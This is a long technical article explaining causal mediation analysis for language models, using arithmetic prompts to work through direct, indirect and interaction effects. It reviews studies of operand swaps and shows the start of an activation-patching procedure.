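# Causal mediation analysis of how operands and intermediate results drive language model outputs

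## Background: causal effects in a network whose every activation can be set

Causal mediation analysis is a set of methods for measuring how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through a particular intermediate variable and how much bypasses it. Statisticians and epidemiologists developed it to study how treatments affect patients. Since 2020 researchers have also applied it to language models, where the cause is a change in the prompt, the outcome is a change in the model's answer, and the intermediate variable is something inside the network or in the text the model writes before answering.

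A model asked "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" can reach 32 by adding the two operands, the numbers in the problem. Adding 5 and 7 gives 12, so it puts 2 in the units place and carries 1 to the tens. It can also reach 32 without adding, if training has associated 25 with a few other numbers, 32 most strongly. Asking more questions helps somewhat, because a shortcut tied to 25 will fail when the second operand becomes 9. But an analyst cannot tell from accuracy whether a particular correct answer came from addition, the shortcut, or both. To find out, the analyst has to change something and measure the effect on the output.

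### From prompt to answer in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens and produces a probability for every possible next token. A token may be a word, part of a word or a number, and "25" is one token in some models and two in others. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

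Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at the question mark can come to depend on the 25 and the 7. It consists of several heads that run side by side, each with its own weighting of the earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h for the vector at one position:

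- after attention: h′ = h + Attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)
- after the MLP: h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

This running total is the residual stream. Because every component adds to it and none overwrites it completely, information from an early layer can reach the end of the network without passing through any particular later head or MLP. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this gives every component of a transformer a bypass. It is therefore normal for an effect to avoid the component under study.

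At the last position, the network converts the final vector into one score per token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit of "32" exceeds that of "34" by 2, then "32" is about 7.4 times as probable (e² ≈ 7.4). Analysts usually measure logits or probabilities because these can change even when the top answer stays the same.

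The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. They vary from prompt to prompt, while the weights used to compute them are fixed after training.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which gives the value of one variable from its direct causes. With an input X, an output Y and one variable M between them, the model is

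M = f(X) and Y = g(X, M).

M is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. The standard illustration comes from Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). A drug taken for a disease causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

In medicine, the equations are unknown and contain terms for everything the investigator left out. A neural network's equations are known and leave nothing out, but there are far too many of them to read. In the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) treat the network's computation graph as a causal graph in which any component can serve as a mediator: a whole layer, an attention head, an MLP, a single neuron, or a direction in activation space.

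The do-operator denotes an intervention. Writing do(M = m) means replacing the equation for M with the constant m and leaving every other equation unchanged. This differs from selecting the cases in which M happened to equal m. Pearl's *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014) illustrates this difference with an optional educational programme. If motivated students both sign up for it and do more homework, comparing the homework of participants and non-participants does not show the programme's effect on homework.

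The same problem arises in networks. Suppose an activation is high whenever the units digits of the operands sum to ten or more. Across ordinary runs, high values will correlate with answers that involve a carry, even if nothing later in the network uses the activation, because the operands determine both the activation and whether there is a carry.

### The effects, worked on four runs

Let prompt 0 be "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" and prompt 1 the same question with 9 in place of 7. The mediator M is some activation, and M(0) and M(1) are its values when the network runs on prompts 0 and 1. The output Y is the logit of "34" minus the logit of "32", shifted to be zero in the ordinary run on prompt 0. Y(x, m) is the output on prompt x with M set to m. The numbers below are invented, and 0 and 1 in the column headings stand for M(0) and M(1).

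| | Mediator at 0 | Mediator at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 0 (25 and 7) | Y(0,0) = 0 | Y(0,1) = 2 |
| Prompt 1 (25 and 9) | Y(1,0) = 1 | Y(1,1) = 6 |

Two of the cells, Y(0,0) and Y(1,1), are ordinary runs. The other two are hybrids, which the analyst can produce only by inserting an activation from one run into the other.

**Total effect.** This is the change in the output when the prompt changes and everything downstream responds:

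TE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 6 − 0 = 6.

**Controlled direct effect.** Here the prompt changes while the analyst holds the mediator at one chosen value m:

CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m).

The controlled direct effect is 1 − 0 = 1 with the mediator set to 0 and 6 − 2 = 4 with it set to 1, so the effect means little unless the analyst states the mediator's value. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace the idea to a 1986 paper by Robins. They also note that its main requirement is being able to describe a well-defined intervention on the mediator.

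**Pure direct effect.** Instead of choosing one value for every case, the analyst can hold the mediator at whatever value it had on the baseline prompt:

PDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 1 − 0 = 1.

The result equals the controlled direct effect at 0 for this single pair of prompts. The two can differ across a thousand pairs, because M(0) varies between baseline prompts while a controlled effect uses the same m for every pair.

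**Pure indirect effect.** No constant will isolate the indirect route. Holding the mediator still closes that route, and there is no further variable to hold that would close the direct one. Pearl's way round this in 2001 was to leave the input alone and give the mediator the value it would have had under the other input:

PIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 2 − 0 = 2.

**Total indirect effect.** The same switch of the mediator, made while the network runs on the changed prompt, gives a different figure:

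TIE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = 6 − 1 = 5.

**Interaction.** The gap between 5 and 2 is the part of the total effect that appears only when the mediator and the rest of the network change together:

INT = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3.

The total effect is TE = PDE + PIE + INT, or 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Since TIE = PIE + INT, TE also equals PDE + TIE, or 1 + 5. Robins and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland published this two-part split in 1992.

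The formula Y = X + 2M + 3XM reproduces the whole table. Its last term is the interaction. Without it, the model would be linear, the controlled direct effect would be 1 at every value of the mediator, and the pure and total indirect effects would both be 2. Social scientists worked for decades with linear models, in which most of these distinctions do not arise and one can get the indirect effect by subtracting or multiplying regression coefficients. Transformers have many nonlinear steps, so an analyst cannot assume the interaction is zero.

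A total effect can come entirely from the interaction between a treatment and its mediator. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone. If success counts as 1, the outcome is 1 when both are present and 0 in the other three cases. The pure direct and pure indirect effects are therefore both 0, while the total effect is 1.

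It can also be negative, for example when either of two routes could produce most of the effect alone. Suppose that Y(1,0) and Y(0,1) are both 5 and Y(1,1) is 6. The pure indirect effect is then 5, but the total indirect effect is only 1, because on the changed prompt the other route already produces 5 without the mediator's change. An analyst who computed only the total indirect effect could well dismiss a component that can produce most of the answer by itself.

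### Two quantities under one name

Published papers use the term "natural indirect effect" for two different measures of the mediated effect. In the four-cell table, one is a third of the total effect (2 out of 6) and the other is five sixths (5 out of 6).

The confusion began with a change of vocabulary. Robins and Greenland wrote of "pure" and "total" effects. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Pearl kept their definition of the pure direct effect but renamed it "natural". His natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) followed his usage in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which brought the method to language models. But Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, use "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect.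 Vaidyanathan and colleagues do the same, on the ground that the corresponding intervention is now more common in practice.

| Formula | Value in the example | Pearl (2001); Vig and colleagues | Ban and colleagues; Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 2 | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect |
| Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 5 | (minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change) | natural indirect effect |

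The entry in brackets follows from a theorem in Pearl's 2001 paper. If prompt 1 is the baseline and the change is from 9 back to 7, the natural indirect effect in his sense is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)) = −5. So the disagreement over names is partly about which prompt is the baseline. The general formula in the Mueller survey doesn't specify the baseline. It takes the output of a normal run and subtracts the output of the same run with the mediator set to an alternative value. With the table's values, this gives 5 if the normal run uses prompt 1 and −2 if it uses prompt 0.

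Readers of such a paper should therefore check the formula and the base prompt before the effect's name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two quantities can rank a model's components quite differently, so the choice between them matters in practice. Where resources allow, reporting all four cells lets readers calculate every effect above, because each is a difference between cells. Shares need more care than differences, because "the proportion mediated" can exceed 100 per cent or become meaningless if the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs or the total is close to zero.

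### Why do-calculus is seldom necessary, and when it returns

The do-operator and do-calculus are easy to confuse. The operator denotes an intervention. The calculus, which Pearl introduced in the 1990s, is a set of three rules for working out the result of an intervention that nobody has carried out. Given a causal graph, and provided that certain variables are independent in suitably pruned versions of it, the rules allow an analyst to

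- add or drop an observation,
- exchange an intervention on a variable for an observation of that variable, or
- add or drop an intervention.

If repeated use of the rules removes every "do" from an expression, ordinary data are enough to estimate it.

The best-known result of this kind is the adjustment formula. When the only common cause of M and Y is X, and X is on record,

P(Y | do(M = m)) = Σₓ P(Y | M = m, X = x) P(X = x).

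In the example, suppose that an analyst has only a log of ordinary runs, half on prompt 0 and half on prompt 1. Every run has either mediator 0 and output 0, or mediator 1 and output 6. Simply comparing these outputs suggests that the mediator's effect is 6, but the true average effect of setting it is (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5. Adjustment cannot recover that figure because it requires the output on prompt 0 with the mediator at 1, and no ordinary run has that combination. A longer log would not help, because in a deterministic network the prompt determines the mediator.

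The problem disappears when the analyst has access to the activations and can run prompt 0, overwrite the activation and read off 2. Vig and colleagues observe that this sidesteps the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can see how the same patient would have fared under a different treatment. Pure and total effects are especially hard to measure in people because they require the outcome under one treatment combined with the mediator from the other, which even an experiment that randomises both treatment and mediator does not generally supply. Pearl wrote in 2014 that this obstacle, which Robins and Greenland had noted in 1992, led researchers to abandon natural effects for nine years. He revived them in 2001 by stating assumptions under which data could identify them, though Richardson and Rotnitzky stress that no randomised experiment could test the extra assumption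 involved. In a network, computing the same quantity takes two forward passes and one assignment.

An analyst who can set every activation can measure the number in each cell. This does not guarantee that a hybrid run resembles anything the network does on ordinary text, or that the chosen activation carries the quantity the analyst has in mind.

The older machinery comes back whenever the variable of interest is out of reach:

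- Many commercial models return text and at most a few probabilities. An outsider can change the prompt but not the activations.
- The cause may lie in training. Whether a model is better at sums with 25 because 25 is common in its training data is a question about a variable that few people can afford to set, since setting it means training the model again.
- The mediator may be a concept without a known location. "The partial sum" is a well-defined number, but until someone finds which activations hold it there is nothing to overwrite, and a controlled direct effect has no clear meaning.
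- The data may be transcripts of conversations that have already taken place, in which the difficulty of a problem influences both the written reasoning and the final answer.

In these cases the analyst needs a causal graph, assumptions about what is missing from it, and either the rules of do-calculus or a formula derived from them.

### From gender bias to arithmetic

Vig and colleagues first applied causal mediation analysis to language models by studying pronouns. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. For this prompt, the probability of "he" was about 3.1 per cent and that of "she" about 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so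 the total effect here was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They then treated individual neurons and attention heads as mediators.

Over a set of 2,873 such prompts, the average total effect in the small version of GPT-2 was 112. In a copy with random weights it was 0.12, so the effect comes from training. On a second dataset, where the edit changed "she" to "he", switching only 10 of the model's 144 attention heads matched the effect of switching all of them.

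The study also includes early results on interaction. In the small model, the neurons' separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, while switching all the neurons together gave an effect of 112.3. Neurons with negligible individual effects can therefore have a large joint effect. For attention heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3 per cent, and direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. The paper describes this as surprising for such a nonlinear model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later attributed it to the edit, since changing one pronoun barely changes the activations and leaves little room for interaction.

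Ban and colleagues studied whether models' outputs reflect that "Mia and Lin laughed" implies "Mia laughed", while "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" may describe a joint effort. Their outcome was the odds that a model assigns to "does not follow", and they measured each effect as the logarithm of a ratio of these odds. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect always sum exactly to the total effect, however strong the interaction. The indirect effect includes the interaction, just as the 5 in the table includes the 3. The proportional measure of Vig and colleagues has a different weakness: it would require dividing by the baseline output, which is 0 in the table.

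In 2023 researchers began applying the same interventions to arithmetic, with the operands as the cause and the predicted result as the outcome. Sums have an advantage over pronouns because the correct answer to every altered prompt is known in advance, and researchers can change both operands without changing the result, as when 25 + 7 becomes 24 + 8. This distinguishes components that respond to the sum, which should behave the same way on both prompts, from those that respond to the number 25, which should not.

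## Drawing the causal graph and choosing pairs of prompts

Before setting any activation, an analyst can edit the prompt and see how the model's answer changes. In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) drew a causal graph for doing this with arithmetic word problems. The method needs only the model's output probabilities. The original and edited prompts can also be used for patching, which replaces an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from the other.

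### The graph

Stolfo and colleagues split a word problem into a template with gaps and the numbers that fill them. Take a problem in which Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. Its template calls for addition, and it also contains material that has no bearing on the calculation, such as Mark and the trees. This gives five variables:

- N, the operands (12 and 13)
- O, the operations (one addition)
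- S, the surface wording, meaning whatever in the template does not affect the operations
- G, the correct result (25), which depends on N and O
- R, the model's answer

The correct path, N → G → R, runs from the operands through the correct result to the model's answer. Changing 25 + 7 to 25 + 9 changes the correct result from 32 to 34, and a model that adds will change its answer to match. Two spurious paths bypass G. N → R covers every other influence of the numbers, such as a learned association between 25 and 32. S → R covers the influence of the wording. For example, a story about trees might make some number more likely regardless of the operands. Stolfo and colleagues call a strong response to G "sensitivity" and a weak response along the spurious paths "robustness".

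Unlike an activation, the mediator G is a fact about the question, and the analyst cannot overwrite it. No prompt has the operands 25 and 7 and the correct result 34, so the hybrid runs in the four-cell table have no equivalent for G.

### Swaps that keep the result and swaps that change it

The direct effect of N is still measurable because many pairs of operands have the same sum. Replacing 25 + 7 with 14 + 18 changes both operands but keeps the correct result at 32, so it is a result-preserving swap. Replacing it with 25 + 9 is a result-changing swap.

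In the notation of the four runs, the result-preserving swap gives

CDE(32) = Y(14 and 18, G = 32) − Y(25 and 7, G = 32).

This is a controlled direct effect with the mediator held at 32, although the analyst holds it there only by choosing suitable operands. Since G has the same value on both prompts, the swap's pure direct effect equals its total effect, and both indirect effects are zero.

Stolfo and colleagues repeat the swap for many problems, each time drawing new operands from those that give the same result, and average the changes. Each problem has its own correct result, so they are averaging the controlled direct effect over G. This effect can vary with the mediator's value, so the weights in the average matter. They treat operands as uniformly distributed over all pairs whose result lies between 1 and 300. For addition, 31 ordered pairs make 32 and 199 make 200, so the result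 200 counts more than six times as much as 32. Three-digit results carry 89 per cent of the weight. An estimate of the effect for small sums would need other weights. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) uses the term "standardized direct effect" for an average over whatever distribution of the mediator the investigator chooses. Any report of such an effect should state that distribution.

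To estimate the total effect, they draw the new operands without requiring the same result. Subtracting the direct effect from this total does not give the effect through G, because the two averages come from different pairs of prompts, and the total splits exactly into direct and indirect parts only within one pair. For example, changing 25 + 7 to 25 + 9 for the total effect moves one operand by 2, while changing it to 14 + 18 for the direct effect moves both by 11. Comparing the averages can show that answers change more often when the correct result changes than when it stays the same, but not what share of the effect passes through the correct result.

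### Changing the wording and the operation

To measure S → R, Stolfo and colleagues change the template but keep the operands and the operations. In one pair, the first prompt describes a shop ordering 6 cases of 17 T-shirts, and the second describes 17 friends who each need 6 tickets for a roller coaster. The answer to both is 102. The graph has no mediator between S and R, so the direct effect of the wording is also its total effect.

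Such effects can be specific. *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024) compared problems that say Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice with problems that say Alice has 3 more than Bob. Finding Bob's apples requires the same subtraction in both cases, but "more" suggests addition. The study tested models including GPT-4 Turbo and several from the LLaMA 2 and Mistral families. Almost all of them, like children, did significantly worse on the second kind of problem.

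The operation is harder to isolate because changing it also changes the wording. For example, "What is the difference between 25 and 7?" and "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" differ in both their correct results and their wording. Stolfo and colleagues therefore measure the total effect of replacing the template, which alters both O and S, and the direct effect of S alone. The difference between these effects roughly indicates how much the operation contributes.

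Suppose that replacing the whole template changes 90 per cent of answers, that rewording alone changes 30 per cent, and that an answer changes exactly when rewording or changing the operation would have changed it alone. Subtraction gives 60 per cent for the operation alone, but this is the minimum, and it is correct only if no answer would change under both alterations separately. The figure is 86 per cent if the two act independently, and 90 per cent if changing the operation changes every answer that rewording does.

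### Two ways of scoring a swap

The simpler outcome measure is change of prediction. It is 1 if the model's most probable answer differs between the two prompts and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of pairs in which the answer changes.

The other measure is the relative change in confidence. Let P be the probabilities on the first prompt and P′ those on the second, and let g and g′ be the two correct results. The score is

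½ × [ (P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′) ].

In an example with invented numbers, a swap from 25 + 7 to 25 + 9 lowers the probability of "32" from 0.6 to 0.002, so the first fraction is 299. The swap also raises the probability of "34" from 0.005 to 0.5, so the second fraction is 99. The score is their average, 199.

In a result-preserving swap, g′ = g. If the swap multiplies the probability of the correct result by c, the first fraction becomes 1/c − 1 and the second c − 1. The score is then

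(c + 1/c − 2) / 2 = (c − 1)² / 2c.

This score is never negative, and it is zero only when c = 1. Doubling or halving the probability gives a score of 0.25. When the change is small, the two fractions nearly cancel because they have opposite signs, so a 10 per cent rise gives a score below 0.005. In a result-changing swap, both fractions are normally positive, so they do not cancel. If the old result was c times as probable before the swap and the new result is c times as probable after it, the score is c − 1.

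| Factor c by which the probabilities change | Score, result unchanged | Score, result changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0045 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 49.0 | 99 | 2.0 |

So the measure can make the total effect look 22 times the direct effect even when both kinds of swap change probabilities by the same factor. Each fraction in the formula is a proportional difference, which Pearl mentions as a legitimate alternative to the plain difference. The exaggeration comes from averaging two proportional differences that have different prompts as their baselines.

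One pair can also dominate an average over many pairs. If 99 result-changing swaps score 1 and another scores 1,000 because the new result started with a tiny probability, the mean is about 11. Using logarithms largely prevents this. An analyst can score a result-preserving swap as the absolute value of ln c, and a result-changing swap as the average of the logarithms of its two ratios. Equal factors then get equal scores.

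### Results from the GPT models of 2019 to 2022

Stolfo and colleagues tested thirteen GPT models: five versions of GPT-2, four open models from the research group EleutherAI, and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They took 437 two-operand and 307 three-operand templates from three collections of word problems. They turned each question into an unfinished statement so that the model's next token would be its answer, with no working written out first. They also limited the numbers to between 1 and 300 so that each would be a single token.

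Measured by changes in confidence, the total effect of the operands was 30 times the direct effect for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 1,000 times for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion. A ratio of 1,000 can arise even if an irrelevant swap doubles or halves the probability of the correct answer (a score of 0.25), provided a relevant swap multiplies each probability by 251 (a score of 250). Both models changed their answers almost as often after result-preserving swaps as after result-changing ones, with a gap of 5.2 percentage points for GPT-NeoX. GPT-NeoX evidently shifted probability towards the new correct result, usually without making it the top answer.

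The measures disagreed in the opposite direction for the largest GPT-3 models, called Davinci. Their direct effect was the highest of all the models when measured by confidence, but low when measured by changed answers. This can happen when the correct result remains the most likely answer but its probability falls, for example from 0.9 to 0.3, which scores 0.67 in confidence. OpenAI's interface also affected these figures because it returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens. For the direct effect in confidence, Stolfo and colleagues dropped every pair in which the correct result was missing from either prompt's list. In some of those pairs, its probability had presumably collapsed, so the estimate is probably too low.

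Davinci-003 performed best on two-operand problems. It changed its answer after 17 per cent of result-preserving swaps and far more often after result-changing ones. Stolfo and colleagues give the difference between the direct and total effects as 84 per cent. On three-operand problems, the direct effect rose to 0.87, meaning the model changed its answer 87 per cent of the time even though the correct answer stayed the same. As a check, the researchers deleted the question from each template, which left the models with nothing to compute. The total and direct effects were then roughly equal.

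### What has changed by 2026

Simple word problems are no longer very informative, because a recent model can solve nearly all of them. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in word problems, kept the required steps the same and recomputed the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B correctly answered 98.8 per cent of the altered problems from MAWPS, one of the collections that Stolfo and colleagues used, and all 570 from the similar MultiArith. Such models can reason in writing before they answer, so their improvement over earlier models is little evidence of what they can compute in a single step.

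The models still made errors on longer problems. On altered problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions that take two to eight steps, GPT-OSS scored 87.8 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.6 per cent and Google's Gemma 4 31B 74.2 per cent. Barker and colleagues report these as drops of 12 to 26 points from 100 per cent, because they kept only problems that GPT-OSS had solved in their original form, but the other two models had not necessarily solved them. Gemma 4 answered 1,627 of the 2,000 original problems correctly, so it can have solved at most 86 per cent of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the problems left after later filtering were typical, Gemma 4's drop was about 12 points or less, not 26. Some of GPT-OSS's drop also comes from choosing problems on the basis of a single correct answer. Its accuracy on all the original problems was 94 per cent.

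Changing the numbers in a problem can also make it harder. Researchers at Apple built the GSM-Symbolic benchmark by varying the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems, and took the resulting drops in accuracy as evidence that models do not really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the original open-weight models, using a statistical model that allows for some templates being harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly for only 8 of them. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in 4 of the 8. For two other models, Długosz et al. found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

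Wording has become less of a problem for the stronger models. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 4,473 altered versions of 100 problems. The stronger models coped well with rewording, typing errors and changes of layout, but all four failed under conflicting instructions, which ranged from a hint at the wrong operation to an order to disregard the task.

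However, a hint at the wrong operation is hard to class as surface wording, since a reader could reasonably take it as part of O. The same doubt applies to tests that add a supposedly irrelevant sentence. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran one such test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and reproduced the large drop in accuracy, but the drop was far smaller after it removed problems in which the extra sentence might have affected the calculation. A wording swap therefore measures S → R only if the new text leaves no doubt about which operations are required.

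### Why a direct effect need not be a shortcut

A model that answers by shortcut will show a direct effect of N, but a direct effect of N does not prove that the model used a shortcut. Labelling problems "spurious" encourages that inference. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses data in which a problem that a model always solves gets this label if any of several kinds of rewrite lowers accuracy by 0.25 or more. Using the worst result from several rewrites makes the label sensitive to chance. If a model answers every version correctly 95 per cent of the time, and each of seven kinds of rewrite gets four runs, the probability of at least one miss in the 28 runs is 76 per cent, and one miss is enough for a drop of 0.25.

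Mistakes also produce a direct effect in the results for GPT-3. If a model is right on 91 per cent of prompts, its errors are independent, and no two wrong answers coincide, then both answers are correct in 83 per cent of pairs (0.91² ≈ 0.83). The answer changes in the other 17 per cent, which matches the figure for Davinci-003. On the same assumptions, the three-operand figure of 0.87 corresponds to an accuracy of 36 per cent. A model could reach either figure by attempting the right calculation and making errors at these rates.

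The failures need not be random either, because a swap that preserves the result can change how hard the calculation is. One pair that Stolfo and colleagues use to illustrate the direct effect changes 13 × 10 to 65 × 2. Both equal 130, but the first only requires writing a zero after 13, while the second involves a carry.

When models add numbers, they get some carries wrong much more often than others. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Many of the errors were "close carries", in which the model carried from a column that summed to 9 or failed to carry from one that summed to 10. These errors looked largely independent. If they are, and the model gets each such column wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n such columns right with probability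 (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming it makes no other errors. This is about 90 per cent for p = 0.02 and n = 5. Both 11 + 19 and 10 + 20 make 30, but the units sum to 10 in the first and to 0 in the second, so a model with this weakness will be less reliable on the first even though it is adding in both cases.

The graph puts this influence on N → R because G is its only mediator. Including a variable C for the carries adds the path N → C → R, which bypasses the correct result but is part of the correct procedure. A nonzero direct effect therefore means that something about the operands matters besides their correct result. An analyst has to rule out carries and other sources of difficulty before calling it spurious. A zero effect is also inconclusive, because a model that had memorised every sum in the range would give the same answer to 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, as would a model that computed them.

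The content of the wrong answers can be better evidence. If a model still answers 32 after 25 + 7 is changed to 25 + 9, recall is a likely explanation. *GeoLaux* (2025), a geometry benchmark, checked for this by changing the numbers in 159 problems. Accuracy did not change significantly, and models almost never gave the old answers.

### Rules for matching pairs

The following swaps all leave the result of 25 + 7 at 32, but they differ in what else they change.

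| New operands | Carry from the units | Digits in each operand | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 + 8 | yes, as before | 2 and 1, as before | few; both operands stay close to the old ones |
| 28 + 4 | yes | 2 and 1 | larger shift in both operands |
| 14 + 18 | yes | 2 and 2 | one extra digit to read |
| 16 + 16 | yes | 2 and 2 | repeated operand |
| 20 + 12 | no | 2 and 2 | round number |
| 31 + 1 | no | 2 and 1 | adding 1 may amount to counting |

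**The carry out of every column should match.** Of the 30 other ordered pairs of positive integers that make 32, 10 involve no carry, so random sampling would change the carry in a third of these swaps. In two-operand addition, the sum of each column, including any carry coming in, equals the digit of the answer plus ten times the carry going out. If the result and all the carries match, the column sums therefore match too. Matching every carry also rules out pairing 147 + 255 with 151 + 251. Both make 402 and carry from the tens, but only the first carries from the units. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that models, which write the leading digit first, anticipate carries by looking only one digit ahead. The tens digits in 147 + 255 add up to 9, so looking one digit ahead cannot settle whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. It is enough for 151 + 251, because the tens digits add up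 to 10 and carry whatever the units are.

**Results that contain 0 or 9 need care.** Every sum that ends in 9 has units that add up to exactly 9, and most sums that end in 0 have units that add up to 10. These are the borderline cases that Bie and colleagues describe. A result such as 32 avoids these cases in the units column.

**Matching size and digit patterns.** Długosz and colleagues measure the size of the numbers in a problem by adding their base-10 logarithms. Among pairs that sum to 32, this ranges from 1.49 for 31 + 1 to 2.41 for 16 + 16, and 25 + 7 scores 2.24. They note that their measure ignores carries and token boundaries, so it cannot replace the other checks. Round numbers, doubles and the order of the operands also need matching. But if the match is too close, the swap can miss a shortcut. For example, swapping 25 + 7 for 24 + 8 cannot rule out a shortcut that responds to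 any first operand in the twenties. Using several swaps that change the operands by different amounts is safer.

**Token counts should come from the model's own tokenizer.** According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have tokens for multi-digit numbers, while Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits. So 25 + 7 and 14 + 18 have the same number of tokens in Llama 3 but not in Gemma 2. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, and Bie and colleagues found that it was significantly more accurate when the length of the operands was a multiple of three. Although 998 + 7 and 1001 + 4 both equal 1,005, they are a poor match for GPT-5 because 1001 takes two tokens. Like Gemma 2, the original LLaMA models split numbers into single digits, so Stolfo and colleagues could not compute the change in confidence for them.

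The same rules apply to swaps that change the result. Changing 25 + 7 to 25 + 9 keeps the carry, but changing 25 + 7 to 25 + 4 removes it and gives a result that ends in 9. A difference in the model's behaviour could then come from the lost carry, the final 9 or the new result as a whole.

**Prompts that differ in format or wording should keep the same operands.** *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of writing the operands and the answer, but each comparison uses separate samples of sums, so the differences include sampling variation, as the paper acknowledges. Writing "25" or "twenty-five" in the prompt is also a difference in format and needs its own comparison.

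**An analyst who selects pairs on correctness should treat both prompts alike.** *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changes names and number formats in GSM8K problems, and counts a "flip" when a model solves the original but fails on the rewrite. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time on either version, with independent errors, will flip on 9 per cent of pairs and go from wrong to right on another 9 per cent. An analyst should therefore report both figures, and repeat each prompt several times if the model's answers vary. Patching studies commonly keep only pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly. A result-preserving swap can then never change the prediction, and any direct effect will show only in the probabilities.

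## Patching a component and measuring its effect

Changing the operands in a prompt can show that a model's answer depends on them, but not which parts of the network are responsible. Activation patching can help locate those parts. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) used it to trace how the operands of a simple calculation affect the answer. Like the earlier study of word problems, which Stolfo also led, it compares swaps that change the result with swaps that preserve it.

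### The procedure

The experiment needs a base prompt, on which the patched run takes place, and a source prompt, which supplies the replacement activation. The following steps use 25 + 7 as the base and 25 + 9 as the source.

1. Run the model on the source prompt and record the output of every MLP and attention module at every token.
2. Run it on the base prompt and note the probabilities of the two correct results, 34 for the source and 32 for the base.
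3. Run the base prompt again, but at one layer and one token replace the output of the MLP or the attention module with the recorded one. Everything later in the network responds to the change.
4. Note the two probabilities again and compute the effect.
5. Repeat this for every layer, token and type of module, and average over many pairs of prompts.

Step 3 produces one of the hybrid runs in the four-cell table, Y(0, M(1)).

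Let r be the source prompt's result and r′ the base prompt's. P is a probability in the ordinary base run and P\* the same probability in the patched run. The indirect effect of the module is

IE = ½ × [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ].

Suppose that a patch raises the probability of 34 from 0.02 to 0.10 and lowers the probability of 32 from 0.40 to 0.20. The first fraction is 0.08 / 0.02 = 4 and the second is 0.20 / 0.20 = 1, so the indirect effect is their average, 2.5. The word-problem study measured relative change in confidence the same way, but with a second prompt in place of the patched run.

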